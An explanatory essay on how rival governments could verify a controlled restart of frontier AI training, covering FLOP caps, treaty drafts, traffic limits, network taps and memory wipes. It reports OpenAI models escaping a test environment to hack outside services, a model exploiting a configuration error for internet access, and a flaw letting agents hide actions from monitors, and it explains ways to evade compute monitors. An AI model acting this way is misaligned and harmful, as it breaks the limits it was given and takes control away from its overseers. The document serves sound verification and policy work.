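# Verifying a controlled restart of AI training between rivals

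## Why a restart is harder to check than a stop

A controlled restart is the resumption of AI training, within agreed limits, after rival powers (in practice, the United States and China) have stopped or slowed it. It follows a halt, which is an agreed stop to the training of frontier models, the most capable ones of their day, while people continue to use existing models. Neither government would take the other's word that it was keeping to the terms, so both the halt and the restart depend on verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations.

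Inspectors checking a halt only have to find out whether any frontier training is happening, but after a restart they have to find out how much is happening, what kind it is and what it is for. Much of that leaves no trace outside the data center.

### What the chips are doing

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and training sets their values. Chips called GPUs run a batch of examples through the model and measure how wrong its output is. They then compute a gradient, which gives the direction and amount of change in each weight that would reduce the error. A program called the optimiser shifts all the weights slightly in that direction, completing one training step. A run may take hundreds of thousands of steps. The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that a crash does not erase the whole run.

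Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations (such as multiplications) it takes. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of text would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish in about five weeks. These are round numbers for illustration, but the number of chips is realistic. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI built the model with more than 100,000 GPUs at one of its Stargate sites.

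In a data centre training a model on this scale, groups of chips work on separate slices of the data and have to pool their gradients before the next step can begin. The chips therefore work in a synchronised cycle, and the network between the machines carries enormous traffic. One gradient for a trillion-weight model, at two bytes per weight, is two terabytes.

Inference is the use of a finished model, whose weights stay fixed. In a data hall that serves customers, each small group of chips holds a copy of the model and answers requests independently. The data entering and leaving the hall is mostly text, at a few bytes per token. Activity rises and falls with the customers' daily routines.

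Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes it as a training method that uses feedback to improve how models behave. In a typical run, thousands of copies of a model attempt programming tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so a data hall running reinforcement learning can spend long stretches doing the same kind of work as one that serves customers, between the weight updates that reveal training.

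Scher and Thiergart worked on their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Summary* of the report explains that most chips that run AI models can also train them, so a government that claims to be only running models has to find some way to prove it.

### Why neither side wants to stop alone

Suppose each power can either restrain its training or race. The table ranks the results for each side, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

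| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| **A races** | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

Both sides prefer shared restraint (3 each) to a race (2 each). But A does better by racing whatever B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race. The payoff of 1, for holding back while the other side races, represents a serious danger. An essay in Lawfare calls the race misguided but accepts that second place could mean annihilation if war broke out against an opponent with unassailable AI-powered military dominance. Companies face a milder version of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models outran its ability to control them, and withdrew that commitment in February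 2026. Anthropic's argument for the withdrawal starts from the case of one developer pausing.

The ranking is open to dispute. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that advanced AI could destabilise the world wherever it is built, which would make even racing alone a poor outcome. If the 3s and 4s are swapped, each side wants to restrain itself provided that the other does, but restraint is the better choice only for a side that puts the chance of the other's restraint above one half. Verification therefore matters under either ranking, though it has to achieve less under the second.

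Adding a check changes the payoffs in the original table. Let *p* be the chance that the check detects cheating by one side in time, and suppose that the other side then resumes its own training, so that both get 2. Cheating is now worth 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 2*p*, against 3 for keeping the deal, so cheating is the worse choice once *p* exceeds one half. A larger prize raises this threshold. If winning the race outright were worth 10 instead of 4, the check would have to catch more than seven cheats in eight.

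The same alarm also protects the side that keeps its word, because a government warned in time gets 2 instead of 1. False alarms make honesty less valuable, so a check that raises them must catch real cheating more reliably. If two honest states have a chance *f* of wrecking the deal over a false alarm, honesty is worth only 3 − *f*, and *p* must exceed (1 + *f*)/2.

### Prover and verifier

Researchers call the side being checked the prover and the side checking it the verifier. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the prover operates a computing cluster and tries to show the verifier that it ran no undeclared work there. A declaration is the prover's own statement of what its chips did. The paper deliberately does not address whether the declared work obeys the rules. That problem is fairly small during a halt, because the declaration should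 contain no frontier training, but it becomes most of the verifier's work after a restart.

In a deal between two powers, each must be ready to grant the same access to its own data centres that it demands to the other's. Much of the technical literature does not address this mutual checking. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, lists among its limitations that it does not cover how the United States and China would each confirm that the other's domestic enforcement works.

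Work on verifying AI training is recent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) traces the idea through academic work on replaying a training run from saved weights to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal that chips keep records for inspectors to analyse. These designs were for examining chips and training runs. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart turned to verification between states. They invited readers to treat their report as an answer to how the United States and China would verify a bilateral agreement, and judged that the vast majority of the methods they described first needed years of research. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification for international rules on large-scale AI. Other designs from that year outlined whole agreements, including limits on training and a system for tracking chips. By June 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI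 Research* (2026) had extended this work beyond training runs to the research that makes them more productive.

### What permitted training can conceal

A halt allows no training of frontier models. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) counts a stretch of chip activity as training if it contains at least one complete optimiser step, so a single such step on a frontier model would violate the halt. Negotiators would still have to argue about small research models and where "frontier" begins, but an inspector could identify a violation without asking what the step was for.

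Inspectors can detect training quite well, at least on a laboratory bench. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia GPU, recorded 23.4 hours of activity, and fitted a detector only to the permitted work, inference and idling, so that anything unlike it counted as suspect. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. When run continuously, it caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

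That is an impressive result for a small set-up. The model had 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the example above, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A real verifier would have to pool the signals from many chips or accept a much less sensitive alarm.

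The detector depends on a recording of allowed activity, which would have to include training after a restart. Kimpson tested something close to this as a form of sabotage, in which an operator secretly trains while the inspectors make their reference recordings. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold cut detection of one hidden run from 100% to zero. The monitor raised no alarm on permitted work either, so the verifier had no sign that it had failed. Inspectors might still recognise the signature of a particular approved run, but that requires a much finer distinction than telling training from inference.

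There may often be no detectable difference between permitted and prohibited training. A run with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and a run that will continue to 10²⁶ can be identical until the first reaches its limit. A developer can also stop at the limit, save a checkpoint, and start a "new" run from it next month. Training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and training that makes it better at writing exploits may use the same chips and program with different data.

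A meter on the building's power supply would not solve the problem either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers a case in which the verifier has a perfectly trustworthy meter and the prover controls everything else, including the number formats, the clock speeds and the machines' idle states. The verifier can see total power, but not how it is split between declared and covert work or how much arithmetic is done per watt. The meter cannot even confirm that the declared computation took place. A large approved run can therefore hide a small unapproved one. With the round numbers used earlier, diverting 1% of a 100,000-GPU fleet for a year would deliver about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a tenth of the five-week run.

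Limits in FLOP are a compromise. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might approve development based on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but they consider the science too immature for that and use the size of training runs as a proxy. The proxy is tolerable in a halt, when large runs are forbidden. In a restart, the parties want some large runs to go ahead, so factors the proxy leaves out, such as what the model learns to do, become very important.

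AI Frontiers argues that this worry is misdirected. Inspectors inside the laboratories, with read access to messages, code and computing logs, could enforce quite fine distinctions, such as a rule that allows training for safety but blocks training that greatly raises general ability. This is a good reply to the claim that a restart cannot be checked at all, but it would require each government to open its most valuable laboratories to the other's inspectors.

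### OpenAI's restart of August 2026

No two states have yet tried a controlled restart. The nearest recent event is a pause and restart that one company, OpenAI, arranged for itself. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller training and testing continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then announced that the large run had restarted on 28 August.

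OpenAI wrote the conditions for resuming and judged for itself whether it had met them. It required stronger isolation for code that models write, tighter controls on internet access, and a monitoring system designed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If staff could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of the highest-priority alert, they were to pause the activity. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covered.

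The public record doesn't show that anyone outside OpenAI checked the restart. *Path to Astra* mentions no outside confirmation, and in its post of 18 August OpenAI says only that it intends to involve external organisations. The White House heard about a delay to Astra's release because OpenAI volunteered the information, not through an inspection. Two nonprofit evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, each had a researcher inside the company from 21 July to 11 August. But according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they assessed the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it. They found, among other flaws, a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified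 the patches.

Even a thorough audit of these safeguards could have shown at most what OpenAI was trying to establish, that its models could not escape. A rival government would mainly want to know how large the resumed run was, what it was meant to achieve, and how much the "smaller-scale" work had accomplished in the meantime. To an outside observer, a company that has paused only its largest run may look much like one that has paused nothing.

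In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this time the company had teams of its own AI agents attack the defences, repaired the weaknesses they found, and resumed training after 11 days. Training began again on 1 October. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A government that relied on the company's announcements would therefore have learned of the restart 22 days late.

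## Arrangements that would let some training resume

OpenAI set the terms of its own restart and could have changed them at any time. Two governments would need terms that both had accepted in advance. Researchers have proposed several kinds, which differ mainly in how much training they permit, from none at all to any run that the other side is told about first.

### Inference only

The strictest arrangement is the halt itself, with outsiders checking that nobody changes any weights. Most looser arrangements keep this rule as their default but permit certain runs or sites to train. The owners of every other large cluster still have to show that they are only doing inference. Inspectors would check this by limiting and recording the traffic between machines and by rerunning samples of the work.

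A cheater could start from its best existing models. A few weeks of reinforcement learning on diverted chips might improve them at a small fraction of their original cost. A company could also prepare without breaking a rule against changing weights. It could have its models write practice problems, attempt them and grade the attempts, then save the results for when training resumes. The side that did more of this would restart with an advantage, and inspectors would have no grounds to object.

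### Small runs and approved runs in the MIRI draft

In November 2025, MIRI published the fullest draft of a treaty that leaves room for some training, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China to keep anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They call the proposal a halt and expect it might have to last for decades, but small and medium-sized training could continue.

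The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires permission for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and allows smaller runs without permission. It caps further training of any finished model at 10²³ FLOP, even if the model predates the agreement. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, many with weights anyone could download. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they can try to stop large modifications.

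These are low limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the trillion-weight example used earlier would take 120 times the prohibition threshold. On the round numbers from that example, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would pass 10²² FLOP in about four minutes and 10²⁴ in about seven hours. Weekly inspections of such a site could not enforce either limit, so the monitoring would have to be continuous.

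Nobody has to report a training run below 10²² FLOP, so verifying the bottom band depends on controlling the hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. States would have 120 days to move their clusters, would update a register of them every 90 days, and would give 14 days' notice before transferring any chips. At full rated speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

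A single hidden cluster of that size is therefore of little use to a cheater. A developer with a large declared cluster might gain more by chaining small runs together through checkpoints many times a day. The draft forbids states to network small stockpiles of chips or rotate them between sites to escape monitoring. But it sets its FLOP limits per run, and neither its definitions nor its article on training contains a rule for adding up successive runs on one model, so negotiators would need to write one.

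Each run in the middle band needs its own approval. Before starting, the developer hands over all of its training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and gives supervised access to all of its data. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The code may use only whitelisted techniques, so an unfamiliar method is evidence of forbidden research. An international technical body can ask for checkpoints and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

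Few developers would welcome this arrangement. Inspectors are not allowed to take storage devices or data, but they will remember what they read, and a training method can be short enough to memorize. The inspecting side may therefore be the one that cheats, by using inspections to learn its rival's methods. It can also use its veto to block useful work without breaking any rule. On the training side, a cheater would mainly use the permitted training to hide other work. It might also misdescribe its data or train past its estimate, though inspectors who demanded regular checkpoints would have some chance of noticing.

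### Approved code at monitored sites

Governments could save much of this labour by approving a developer's training code and site once, instead of approving every run. The developer would register the code, and monitors at the site would confirm that the chips were running only that code. Under that approval, the developer could train there as often as it liked.

No published treaty draft is built entirely on this rule, but some proposals contain parts of it. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could grant some kinds of work a presumption of approval. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, also from MIRI, describes monitoring equipment that would record enough to identify each forward pass (a single calculation of a model's output from an input). The designers intend the same equipment to help enforce several rules, including a ban on running any model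 that is not on a whitelist. A whitelist of training programs would be a natural extension, but it would be harder to enforce because the weights change at every training step and the monitors would have to track them.

Registered code does not determine what the model learns, so a cheater could still exploit the choice of data. The cheater could also train for longer than expected, unless the permission included a FLOP limit. Approving code therefore has to be combined with some control over data and duration, and each added control brings the arrangement closer to approving each run individually.

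A more drastic version would put all frontier training at one shared site. *5 Plan A scenarios* finds that this would make monitoring easy but governance hard. Both powers would want physical control of the site, choosing its location would be difficult, and researchers there would have a strong incentive to smuggle algorithmic advances home.

### Plan A and a ceiling that both sides raise

The most ambitious proposal for a restart is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It sets out Plan A, which the group says is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

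*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario who is not one of its listed authors, describes how the two governments start by tracking new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories make them, so auditors from both countries can follow each chip to a licensed buyer. The governments then turn to existing chips, which are somewhat harder to find. Most are in data centres too large and power-hungry to hide, and the auditors trace the rest through sales records. The scenario predicts that they will find nearly all of them.

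The chips then move to what the plan calls whitesites, licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect. Monitoring equipment at these sites would let each government see what the other is running. The equipment is not finished, and the essay's author, who has recommended grants to organisations building it, thinks it would take one or two years to get ready.

In the meantime, new training runs are paused. According to *Executive summary*, a reader's summary of the scenario, the pause begins after each country has declared its computing infrastructure, probably relies on inference-only verification, and lasts through a long negotiation. The group's own *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists the capacity to refit data centres for inference-only use as work that has begun but isn't finished. So the opening stage of Plan A, like the later ones, depends on unfinished equipment.

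The restart comes in the early 2030s. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train models and sell access to them, but only in monitored data centres and only up to a ceiling on what the models can do. Both governments raise the ceiling together and by the same amount. Companies must also open their research to one another and to both governments. The governments try to get most of the improvement from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because chips are much easier to count and control than ideas.

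In the mid-2030s the ceiling on AI capability stops rising, at about the level of the most gifted humans. Both countries then use very large numbers of models at that level to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. In case the models are not trustworthy, the plan relies on guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out over the network would take decades.

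The two proposals disagree about when training should resume. Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions only under conditions such as a years-long record of success in alignment research. They regard relying on AI systems to solve alignment as an irresponsible gamble, because early systems powerful enough to do so may be neither aligned nor controllable. *Introducing Plan A* argues in effect that a long halt is a gamble too. Arms control agreements weaken over time, and the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, suspended in 2023, expired in 2026. Any hidden chips keep working throughout a halt, and better algorithms steadily reduce the hardware needed to build something dangerous. How long a halt should last therefore depends a good deal on whether one expects the agreement to fail before the alignment problem is solved.

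Inspectors would have more to do under a shared capability ceiling than under a FLOP cap. Besides knowing where the chips are and what they are running, they have to judge how capable a model is, preferably before it exceeds the limit. They also need a settled rule to enforce. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the plan's basic procedure, in which each side can see the other's research, objects to what it dislikes, and perhaps agrees to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* complains that this is a channel for bargaining and not much of a deal, since a practice is banned when enough countries, weighted by their influence, consider it unsafe. I think this complaint is partly right. Openness about research would show each government what to object to, but an inspector can't report a violation of a rule that the governments are still arguing about.

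The gain from cheating also grows over time. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that chips and unused algorithms pile up while the ceiling holds. Companies must publish new methods even when the governments consider them too dangerous to use, so the paper warns that a defector could adopt every banned technique more or less at once, without having to discover any of them. If the deal then broke down, the resulting race would be much faster than the one the deal had prevented. Plan A would deter this by threatening to destroy the defector's computing hardware.

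This matters because the deal may well break down. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critical essay, cites the scenario's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years.

### A budget for research

Governments could also limit the share of computing that goes into research, without restricting individual runs. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo discussed compute budgets for companies, such as 80% for serving customers and 20% for research and development. The US could impose such budgets at home first and then invite China to match them.

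How much this would slow companies down depends on how they divide their computing now. IFP, a think tank, suggested in an undated analysis that the industry split its computing about equally between training and inference, though it called the future split highly uncertain. If that still held, an 80/20 rule would cut research computing by more than half. Even so, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs running at the rate assumed earlier delivers about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, and a fifth of that would be enough for two of the trillion-weight runs.

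Inspectors would have to classify all of a company's computing as either research or customer service, but reinforcement learning has features of both. A company that recorded its models' practice attempts as customer service could keep a great deal of research out of the budget. Mislabelling even 1% of that fleet would free more than ten times as much computing each year as the MIRI draft normally allows for a single training run. A fixed percentage also favours whoever owns more chips, so Beijing might reasonably ask for a limit in FLOP instead, which Washington might reasonably refuse.

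### Declaring runs without limiting them

The most permissive arrangement has no cap. Each side tells the other about a large run before starting it, perhaps giving its size, location and purpose, and then goes ahead.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required American developers to report training above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* notes that rules based on total training compute still rely on self-reporting, because regulators have no technical means of verifying training. A government may accept self-reporting from companies it can subpoena, but it cannot subpoena a rival state.

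Some crude checks are possible. If one side knows roughly how many chips the other has, it can work out the most computing they could deliver in a year, subtract the declared runs, and ask what the rest was used for. The obvious answer would be inference, which would be hard to dispute without monitoring. Cloud companies' ordinary records could help, since they show roughly what type of job a customer is running and how much computing it uses.

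A cheater gains only surprise, because it could have done the same training openly. This makes cheating less tempting than under a cap, but it also means honest declarations don't limit anyone's training. Declarations would help if each side is racing mainly because it imagines the worst about the other, but they might speed up the race if they confirm those fears.

### Whether FLOP totals are good enough

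Most of these arrangements limit total computation. One good reason to distrust such limits is that a fixed number of operations produces a better model every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a 10²⁴ FLOP run would match a 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run today. Both sides could respect the cap and still end up with the models it was meant to prevent, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts research.

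Counting operations is also difficult. Chips can do more operations per second when they use shorter, less precise numbers, so the MIRI draft counts either the raw total or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Reinforcement learning raises a worse problem, because a run uses operations both to produce attempts and to change weights. If nine-tenths of the operations went into producing attempts, a developer that counted only those used to change weights would report a run a tenth of its real size.

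The reasons for starting with totals anyway are mostly practical. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that frontier training needs enormous computing resources, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A numerical limit also leaves less room for disputes over wording. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The precedent is slightly awkward because the treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure the explosions.

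Simpler checks could also begin sooner. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections to locate chips could start immediately, given access to the data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, offers hope of verifying more detailed rules for data centres, but only after a few years of serious effort and with new hardware. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo likewise expects the tools to become more robust and precise step by step. Amodo has an interest in the matter because it builds such devices, but its view fits the MIRI design, in which equipment installed to enforce a simple rule could later enforce a more detailed one.

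Coarse checks force the parties to forgo some training. If inspectors can measure a run only to within a factor of three, and the parties want to be sure that nobody exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, they have to set the cap near 3 × 10²⁴. Better measurement would let them raise it without taking on more risk. A low FLOP cap is therefore a sensible way to begin a restart, but it would be a poor arrangement to keep for ten years. The table lists the arrangements in rough order of permissiveness. Those in the middle require the most from inspectors, because the parties want to allow a good deal of training while still controlling what it produces.

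| Arrangement | Training it permits | What inspectors must establish | What a cheater gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference only | None | No large cluster is changing a model's weights | Improved versions of existing models |
| Small runs under a cap (10²² FLOP in Scher and colleagues) | Any run below the cap | Undeclared clusters are small, and small runs do not add up to a large one | A larger model, built in many steps |
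| Individually approved runs (10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues) | Runs that both sides approve in writing | Code, data and total FLOP match the application | Cover for other work, or the rival's methods if the inspectors are the cheats |
| Approved code at monitored sites | Any number of runs with registered code | The chips are running that code and nothing else | Free choice of data and, without a FLOP limit, of duration |
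| Shared ceiling (Plan A) | Runs at audited sites that keep models below the ceiling | Where the chips are, what they run and how capable the models are | A sudden lead from published but banned methods |
| Research budget | Any run within a company's share | How much computing goes to customers and how much to research | Extra research, booked as customer service |
| Advance declaration, no cap | Any declared run | No large run is missing from the declarations | Surprise |

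## Holding the remaining compute to inference

When an agreement allows training at only a few sites, most chips are at the other sites, so even small violations there matter. Suppose a country openly trains on 5% of its chips and declares that the other 95% only run finished models. If it secretly trains on a tenth of those, it nearly triples its training compute while every approved run stays within its limit. Limits at the training sites therefore achieve little unless all other sites are verified to run only inference.

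Most of the proposed checks rely on the difference in network traffic between training and inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate this difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. During training, each group of machines holding a copy of the model has to send one 1.3 TB gradient and receive another about every ten seconds, or roughly 260 GB per second in total. A group of 72 GPUs serving the same model to customers needs about 1.4 MB per second, less than a hundred-thousandth as much.

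### Cutting links and capping traffic

A data centre built for training has a fast back-end network joining its racks (cabinets of servers) and an ordinary network that carries customers' requests. In the crudest check, the operator disconnects the fast network and inspectors confirm that it stays disconnected, for which they need only a plan of the building's cabling. Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, thinks governments could do this securely with a year's notice. He suggests replacing the fast links, which he puts at about 400 GB per second, with connections at internet speeds, such as 100 MB per second. This would slow large-scale training, and customers would notice little. But the ordinary network in a modern data centre may be fast enough to carry gradients too, so disconnecting the fast one achieves little unless inspectors also limit the remaining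 traffic.

To limit bandwidth, the two sides first agree how much traffic a rack needs to serve customers. Inspectors then put a device on every cable leaving the rack to count the bytes and keep traffic below the agreed rate. The device does not read the data, so the operator can encrypt everything. The inspectors get an upper bound on how much information the rack could have exchanged.

An update to a trillion-weight model, at one byte per weight, is 10¹² bytes. Sending it under a limit of 10 MB (10⁷ bytes) per second takes 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. If the machines had to share an update after every ten-second training step, they would wait 10,000 seconds for each second of computing, and the five-week training run described earlier would take nearly a thousand years.

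That result depends heavily on the limit, and the published suggestions differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Clymer suggests 100 KB per second for each rack, based on average use. Google was processing about 480 trillion tokens a month in late 2025 on hardware equivalent to some three million H100 chips, which works out to roughly 20 KB per second per rack. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from Lucid Computing, a startup that develops verification tools, bases its limit on the most a rack could handle. A rack of 72 newer GPUs running at full capacity on image-heavy requests might take in 60 MB per second, so the design allows 125 MB per second.

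| Limit on traffic | Basis | Time to send a trillion-byte update |
|---|---|---|
| 100 KB per second | Average text traffic (Clymer) | 116 days |
| 1 MB per second | Tests on four GPUs (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 12 days |
| 10 MB per second | The example above | 28 hours |
| 125 MB per second | A rack's busiest plausible workload (Lucid Computing) | 2.2 hours |
| 400 GB per second | Fast links left in place (Clymer) | 2.5 seconds |

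Each government would have good reasons to prefer a loose limit on its own racks and a tight one on its rival's. Setting separate limits for text and images could narrow the dispute. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend fitting the limit to the work because, in their tests, text requests averaged around 10 KB per second between two servers, while image generation produced bursts of about 700 KB. Video needed less than images because each clip took so long to compute. Training traffic on the same servers ran at 2 to 3 GB per second.

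Their prototype also had practical problems. Loading a model onto the servers breaks the limit, so inspectors need an exception for approved weights, perhaps sent from a server they trust. The monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds. It was also software running on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially spoofable. In a deal between rivals, the monitor would have to be a physical device outside the operator's control, and it would have to count every byte on every link, including the networks technicians use to manage the machines.

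### Training that communicates less

The estimate that a training run would take a thousand years assumes that the machines share a full update after every step. Researchers who want to train one model across distant sites have been working to avoid this. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, each group of machines trains separately for many steps before the groups combine their results.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried a version in which two servers combined results every 500 steps, which cut total traffic between them from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Their alarm still detected the run, because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB per second, far above anything in text inference. But a limit that only slows traffic would have delayed this run much less than an ordinary one. At 1 MB per second, 10 TB takes nearly four months to send and 100 GB takes 28 hours.

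Clymer reads the published research as already allowing at least a thousandfold cut in communication. In the example with the 10 MB limit, that would reduce the wait for each ten-second step from 28 hours to 100 seconds. The five-week run would then take about a year, a serious delay but one a determined government might accept. The published experiments use models far smaller than the frontier, and the methods may work less well across thousands of racks. But a state with a strong reason to solve the problem would do its own research and would not publish it. The two sides would therefore have to set the limit well below what the best known method needs, and review it regularly.

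Lucid Computing's design is meant to restore some of the margin. It divides a data centre into "pods", each just large enough to serve the biggest model currently in use, so a much larger model in training would not fit inside one. A router assigns each customer's request to a pod at random, which prevents pods from keeping up a steady exchange. The auditors, not the operator, would have to decide which pods share a router. Lucid Computing estimates that secretly training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then take at least 350 times as many GPUs, or 350 times as long.

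This figure deserves some caution because an AI system produced the underlying analysis, and Lucid has not yet built the design or let anyone attack it. Loosening the traffic limit tenfold would also cut the penalty tenfold. The figure covers only models too big for a pod, so it leaves out further training of existing models inside a pod, which may be the most attractive way to cheat after a halt.

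### Recording traffic and rerunning samples

The inspectors can't tell from a limit on bytes what the bytes are. To find out, they need a declaration of the program and model each machine is running, and network taps to record what actually passed through the cables.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a scheme in which taps on every wire between the cluster and the outside world compute a commitment, a short fingerprint, of everything that passes. The operator keeps the full data. The auditor later picks some of the records, and the operator must send the matching data to a separate facility. Any change to the data since it was recorded would alter the fingerprint. The facility runs the declared model on the recorded inputs and compares the results with the recorded outputs. Who controls these machines is a hard question that needs separate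 treatment. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* assesses taps on the links between machines inside the cluster separately from taps on traffic entering or leaving it.

If a rerun matches the original output, the auditor has good evidence that the output came from the declared model. A rerun may differ slightly for innocent numerical reasons, so the auditor has to tolerate some mismatch. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* measures that mismatch. The better a permitted computation predicts each piece of output, the less data from undeclared work the output can hide. If a rack may send 100 KB per second and reruns explain 99% of it, about 1 KB per second remains unexplained. Recomputation then limits hidden data as much as a hundredfold cut in bandwidth would, without slowing the service to customers.

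The taps must cover every route by which data can leave, including unintended ones. Inspectors also need a list of approved programs and models, because a successful rerun confirms only that a program ran as declared, and a training program might also pass. The taps record nothing about a computation whose results stay inside the rack, a problem the next two checks address.

### Wiping memory

Inspectors can have the operator erase a rack's memory at intervals and reload only approved weights, to keep changes to a model from building up over days or weeks. But the erasure is hard to prove on machines the inspectors don't trust.

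Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method called a proof of secure erasure. The inspectors send a short random seed, and the rack uses it to generate enough data to fill its memory. They then ask for the values at random locations and set a deadline too short for the rack to recompute them. A rack that answers correctly must have been storing the data, which left no room for anything else. All the memory has to be full at once, or the operator could move files between parts of it during the test. The proof fails if the rack has memory that the inspectors don't know about or can't fill. Clymer calculates that they would have to account for more than 99.99% of the memory, leaving only about 1 GB unaccounted for in a whole rack.

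Wipes are most useful when combined with a traffic limit, because the new information a rack has received since its last wipe can't exceed the limit multiplied by the time elapsed. At 10 MB per second, a daily wipe caps that information at 864 GB, slightly less than the trillion-byte update in the example. A wipe every five minutes would cap it at 3 GB.

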